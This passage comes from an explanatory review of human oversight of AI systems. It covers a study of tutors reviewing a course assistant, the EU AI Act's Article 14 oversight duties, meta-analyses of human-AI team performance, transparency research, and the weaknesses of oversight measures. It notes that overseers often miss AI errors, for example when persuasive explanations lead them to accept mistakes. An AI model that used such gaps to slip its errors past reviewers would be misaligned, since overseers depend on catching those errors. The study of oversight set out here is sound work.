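The last change was an instruction to the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and give less revealing hints. Before then, the tutors' comments had not affected the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them influence what students saw.

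At the second workshop, all eight tutors still had doubts about their impact. One asked whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the assistant. Another complained that comments did not lead to continuing improvements in its answers.

Faas and colleagues call this an oversight problem rather than an interface problem. An interface can show a tutor what her comments have achieved only if they achieve something. Her comments changed the assistant once in three months, and she could not see whether the change helped any students, so her doubts were largely accurate. A message thanking her for improving the assistant might have made her feel better, but it would have given her a false belief. To give her good reason for confidence, the people running the course would have to use the comments regularly and tell tutors what had changed.

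The disagreement about the assistant's goal has a similar cause. One tutor noticed that what seemed a problem in one conversation seemed the opposite in another. An interface can display an agreed standard or show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the assistant has to decide how much help it should give. Until then, nobody can count how many mistakes the tutors catch or miss, because there is no agreement on what counts as a mistake.

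The filter and peer sharing improved the tutors' experience of the work, but the researchers did not measure whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. The filter could make some mistakes harder to find, because nobody may read the dull conversations if everyone chooses the most interesting ones. Reviewing a random sample as well as the conversations tutors choose would reduce this risk.

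The questionnaires only partly matched what tutors said. After the changes, the sense of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But seven of the eight rated the task the same or lower for connection with other people, although they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suspect that peer sharing made tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered. The study had eight participants and about three weeks of use, and it introduced six changes together, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

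Some tutors also valued the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. The researchers warn that this could weaken oversight. A tutor who learns from the assistant how to explain a statistical idea may later judge its explanations by that same standard, and so fail to notice when they are poor.

### What Article 14 requires

Some overseers' understanding will soon be a legal requirement in the European Union. The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that grade students. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Paragraph 4, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers what the overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

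- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations
- monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency known as automation bias

The same paragraph also requires that they can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

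This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as grading and recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, according to an independent online guide of the same name. The duty will therefore apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028.

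An overall accuracy figure would not meet the first requirement, because an overseer can't use it to identify which answers a grading system is likely to misjudge. She would need something like the error descriptions or training tested in the experiments on decision aids.

Article 14 requires providers to make understanding possible but sets no test of whether overseers achieve it. A provider could supply a thorough manual that nobody reads, or a display that people like but misinterpret. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

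The requirement about automation bias may have little effect if providers meet it only with a warning. Warnings did not stop Jain and colleagues' raters from overrelying on the AI.

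## Results pooled across studies and the measures behind them

Most of the experiments so far tested a few interfaces on one or two tasks, often with only a few dozen people. A meta-analysis averages many such results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people and AI systems worked on a task together.

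The meta-analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to measure how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as many overseers do.

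### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

The table shows how people and AI together compared with four baselines. A positive number means that they did better than the baseline.

| Baseline | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did worse alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

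The third row is the main result. The combinations did much better than people alone and did not differ clearly from AI alone, but the row is easy to misread, partly because the paper says at one point that they did worse than "either" partner.

People and AI working together can beat the average for each alone across experiments, yet do worse than the better partner in every experiment. Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time in one experiment and the AI 60 per cent, and these figures are reversed in another. If people and AI together are right 75 per cent of the time in both, they beat the average of 70 per cent for each alone, but the better partner alone scored 80 per cent in each experiment.

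Judged by average performance alone, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger partner. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare, very serious errors. Preventing them is often the overseer's whole purpose, and overall accuracy hardly measures it.

The results varied widely. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI did alone (g = −0.54). Two of Cabrera, Perer and Hong's tasks show the difference. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people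 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review may add less accuracy as AI systems become better than their reviewers at the task.

On tasks that involved choosing an answer or giving a number, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and their average could easily be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant (p = 0.006). Creative work may suit combinations because the person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. Overseers mostly accept, reject or stop things, so the figure for decisions is more relevant to them.

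Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without them. However, these averages come from different experiments, and they treat all explanations as one category. That would hide differences like those in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where quotations from websites helped raters, but reasons given with a verdict made them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

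### Later meta-analyses

The early experiments produced most of the negative result. The average effect was −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but close to zero for 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about supervising advanced AI, notes that the later experiments show no overall effect. The change might have meant that people and AI were learning to work together better.

A newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It uses AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. The first release covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains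 statistically significant.

This time, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). People may have gained without understanding the AI any better, because an explanation that leads them to follow an AI more accurate than they are will raise their accuracy whether or not they can spot its mistakes. The researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and call them exploratory. They checked the AI agents on just 30 papers at each stage.

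Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the original 74 studies gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. The typical study had one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

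When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average effect was 0.30, though the plausible range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. This fits the idea that people can use explanations once they have seen which ones accompany wrong answers. But only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and no study varied only the feedback. Berger and colleagues also count 172 results with explanations, while the original analysis lists 142.

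Even if feedback works, many overseers rarely get it. A grader who approves an incorrect mark from an AI may never learn of the error unless the student complains.

### Reviews of transparent automation

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have tested similar interfaces. They use "transparency" to mean that a display shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 such experiments, about half of them on military tasks such as directing drones. It records whether each outcome improved but does not calculate an average effect.

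Nine experiments measured situation awareness, which is how well an operator perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. More transparency improved it in some and made no difference in others. Mental workload rose in only two experiments, so the extra information seldom overloaded people. Performance improved most consistently when people had to respond to an agent's proposals. In several of these experiments, they became better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones.

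In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators responded faster to faults when displays showed what individual automatic components were doing. But additional displays for an agent that ran the whole plant had no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer abnormal readings with them, possibly because the displays drew attention away from the plant itself.

Later meta-analyses disagree about how much transparency helps. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed, according to the 2025 paper *Transparent systems, opaque results*. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps when the automation is right but can do harm when it is wrong. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could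 not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

Newer experiments suggest that the benefit of transparency depends on the person and the information provided. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only participants who scored higher on a measure of attention used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, but telling them how confident the automation was did not.

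### Predictions, preferences and real decisions

Many studies of explanations ask people to predict an AI's output or say which interface they prefer, and assume that the answers indicate how well people would make decisions with the AI's help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the ingredients it had recognised.

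In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement from its explanation. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with each type of explanation in turn.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
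| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made decisions preferred the list of ingredients, but they corrected significantly more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals (p = 0.01). For example, someone who sees that the AI has matched churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce can tell at once what went wrong. People who predicted what the AI would do preferred the similar meals, and their accuracy did not indicate that either type would be better for catching mistakes.

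Buçinca and colleagues think people put more effort into the explanations when they had to predict the AI than when they judged meals, because they could judge a meal by skipping the explanation and accepting the recommendation. When 11 more people made decisions while thinking aloud, most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as the predictors had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

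The prediction test failed only partly. It showed no difference between the explanations, and accuracy over all decisions didn't either. But the test missed the difference on wrong recommendations, which matters most for oversight. The predictors also saw each meal's true fat content, so the prediction and decision tasks differed in more than the question asked. The experiment shows that a prediction test can mislead, but one comparison of two explanations can't show how often.

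### What each measure can establish

In their meta-analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results on how well people and AI performed together, which is a poor measure of whether people's beliefs became more accurate. In the earlier example of an overseer who reviewed 20 outputs, accuracy was the same with two interfaces, but three times as many errors got through with one as with the other. Joint accuracy can also stay the same when people's beliefs become more accurate, for example when they realise that an AI has misidentified a bird but can't identify it themselves.

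| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system's output | Whether people know what it will do, including when it will fail | Whether they would use this knowledge in their own decisions |
| Situation awareness | Whether people know what is happening and what is likely to happen next | Whether they would intervene correctly |
| Self-reported trust and preference | Whether people are willing to use the system or interface | Whether the system deserves their trust |
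| Confidence compared with accuracy | Whether people know how often they are right | Whether they can do anything about their mistakes |
| Error detection | Whether people reject wrong outputs and accept right ones | Whether they know why an output is wrong or could predict the next error |
| Joint accuracy | Whether people and the system reach right answers together | Whether people understand the system or just follow it |
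| Time and workload | How much effort oversight takes | Whether people who work faster still check properly |

Even measures with the same name can give different results. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment that measured situation awareness in two ways. People's scores on a test of what they knew about the situation improved, but their ratings of their own awareness did not. Trust can also stay the same while performance improves. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), a more transparent display cut the time people took to reach correct decisions by a quarter without changing their trust. Their trust depended, appropriately, on how reliable the automation was.

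To find out whether better beliefs lead to better oversight, researchers would have to measure how well the same people predict an AI system's behaviour and detect its errors, then check whether those who improved at one also improved at the other.

### Weaknesses common to the field

Errors are far more frequent in most experiments than in everyday use, because researchers need enough of them to measure. The simulated AI was wrong about roughly a quarter of the meals, and half the answers were wrong in several of the tests with language models and agents. Suppose an overseer catches 60 per cent of wrong outputs and needlessly rejects 10 per cent of right ones. If half the outputs are wrong, 86 per cent of her rejections are justified. If one in a hundred is wrong, only 6 per cent of her rejections are justified, and she may well conclude that checking is a waste of time. Van de Merwe and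 colleagues describe a related problem, in which supervisors become less likely to notice failures as automation becomes more reliable.

Experiments are also short. Sessions in the study of meals averaged seven minutes for predictions and ten for decisions, which gave people little time to learn the AI's weaknesses or grow careless. The results could therefore underestimate how well experienced overseers perform, or overestimate how well tired ones do.

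Participants often differ from the people who would do the job. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, provided 164 of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Twelve of the 17 transparency experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and their samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

Small samples distort pooled averages most when journals prefer positive results, because a small experiment needs a large effect to reach significance. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses show signs of this bias in the comparison between people assisted by AI and people alone, where smaller experiments reported larger gains. The true benefit of AI assistance may therefore be smaller than the pooled averages.

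They found no clear sign of such bias in the comparison with the better partner, and a preference for positive results would not easily explain a negative average. But when people and the AI are about equally good, chance partly decides which of them scores higher in a small experiment. Using the higher score as the baseline then makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.
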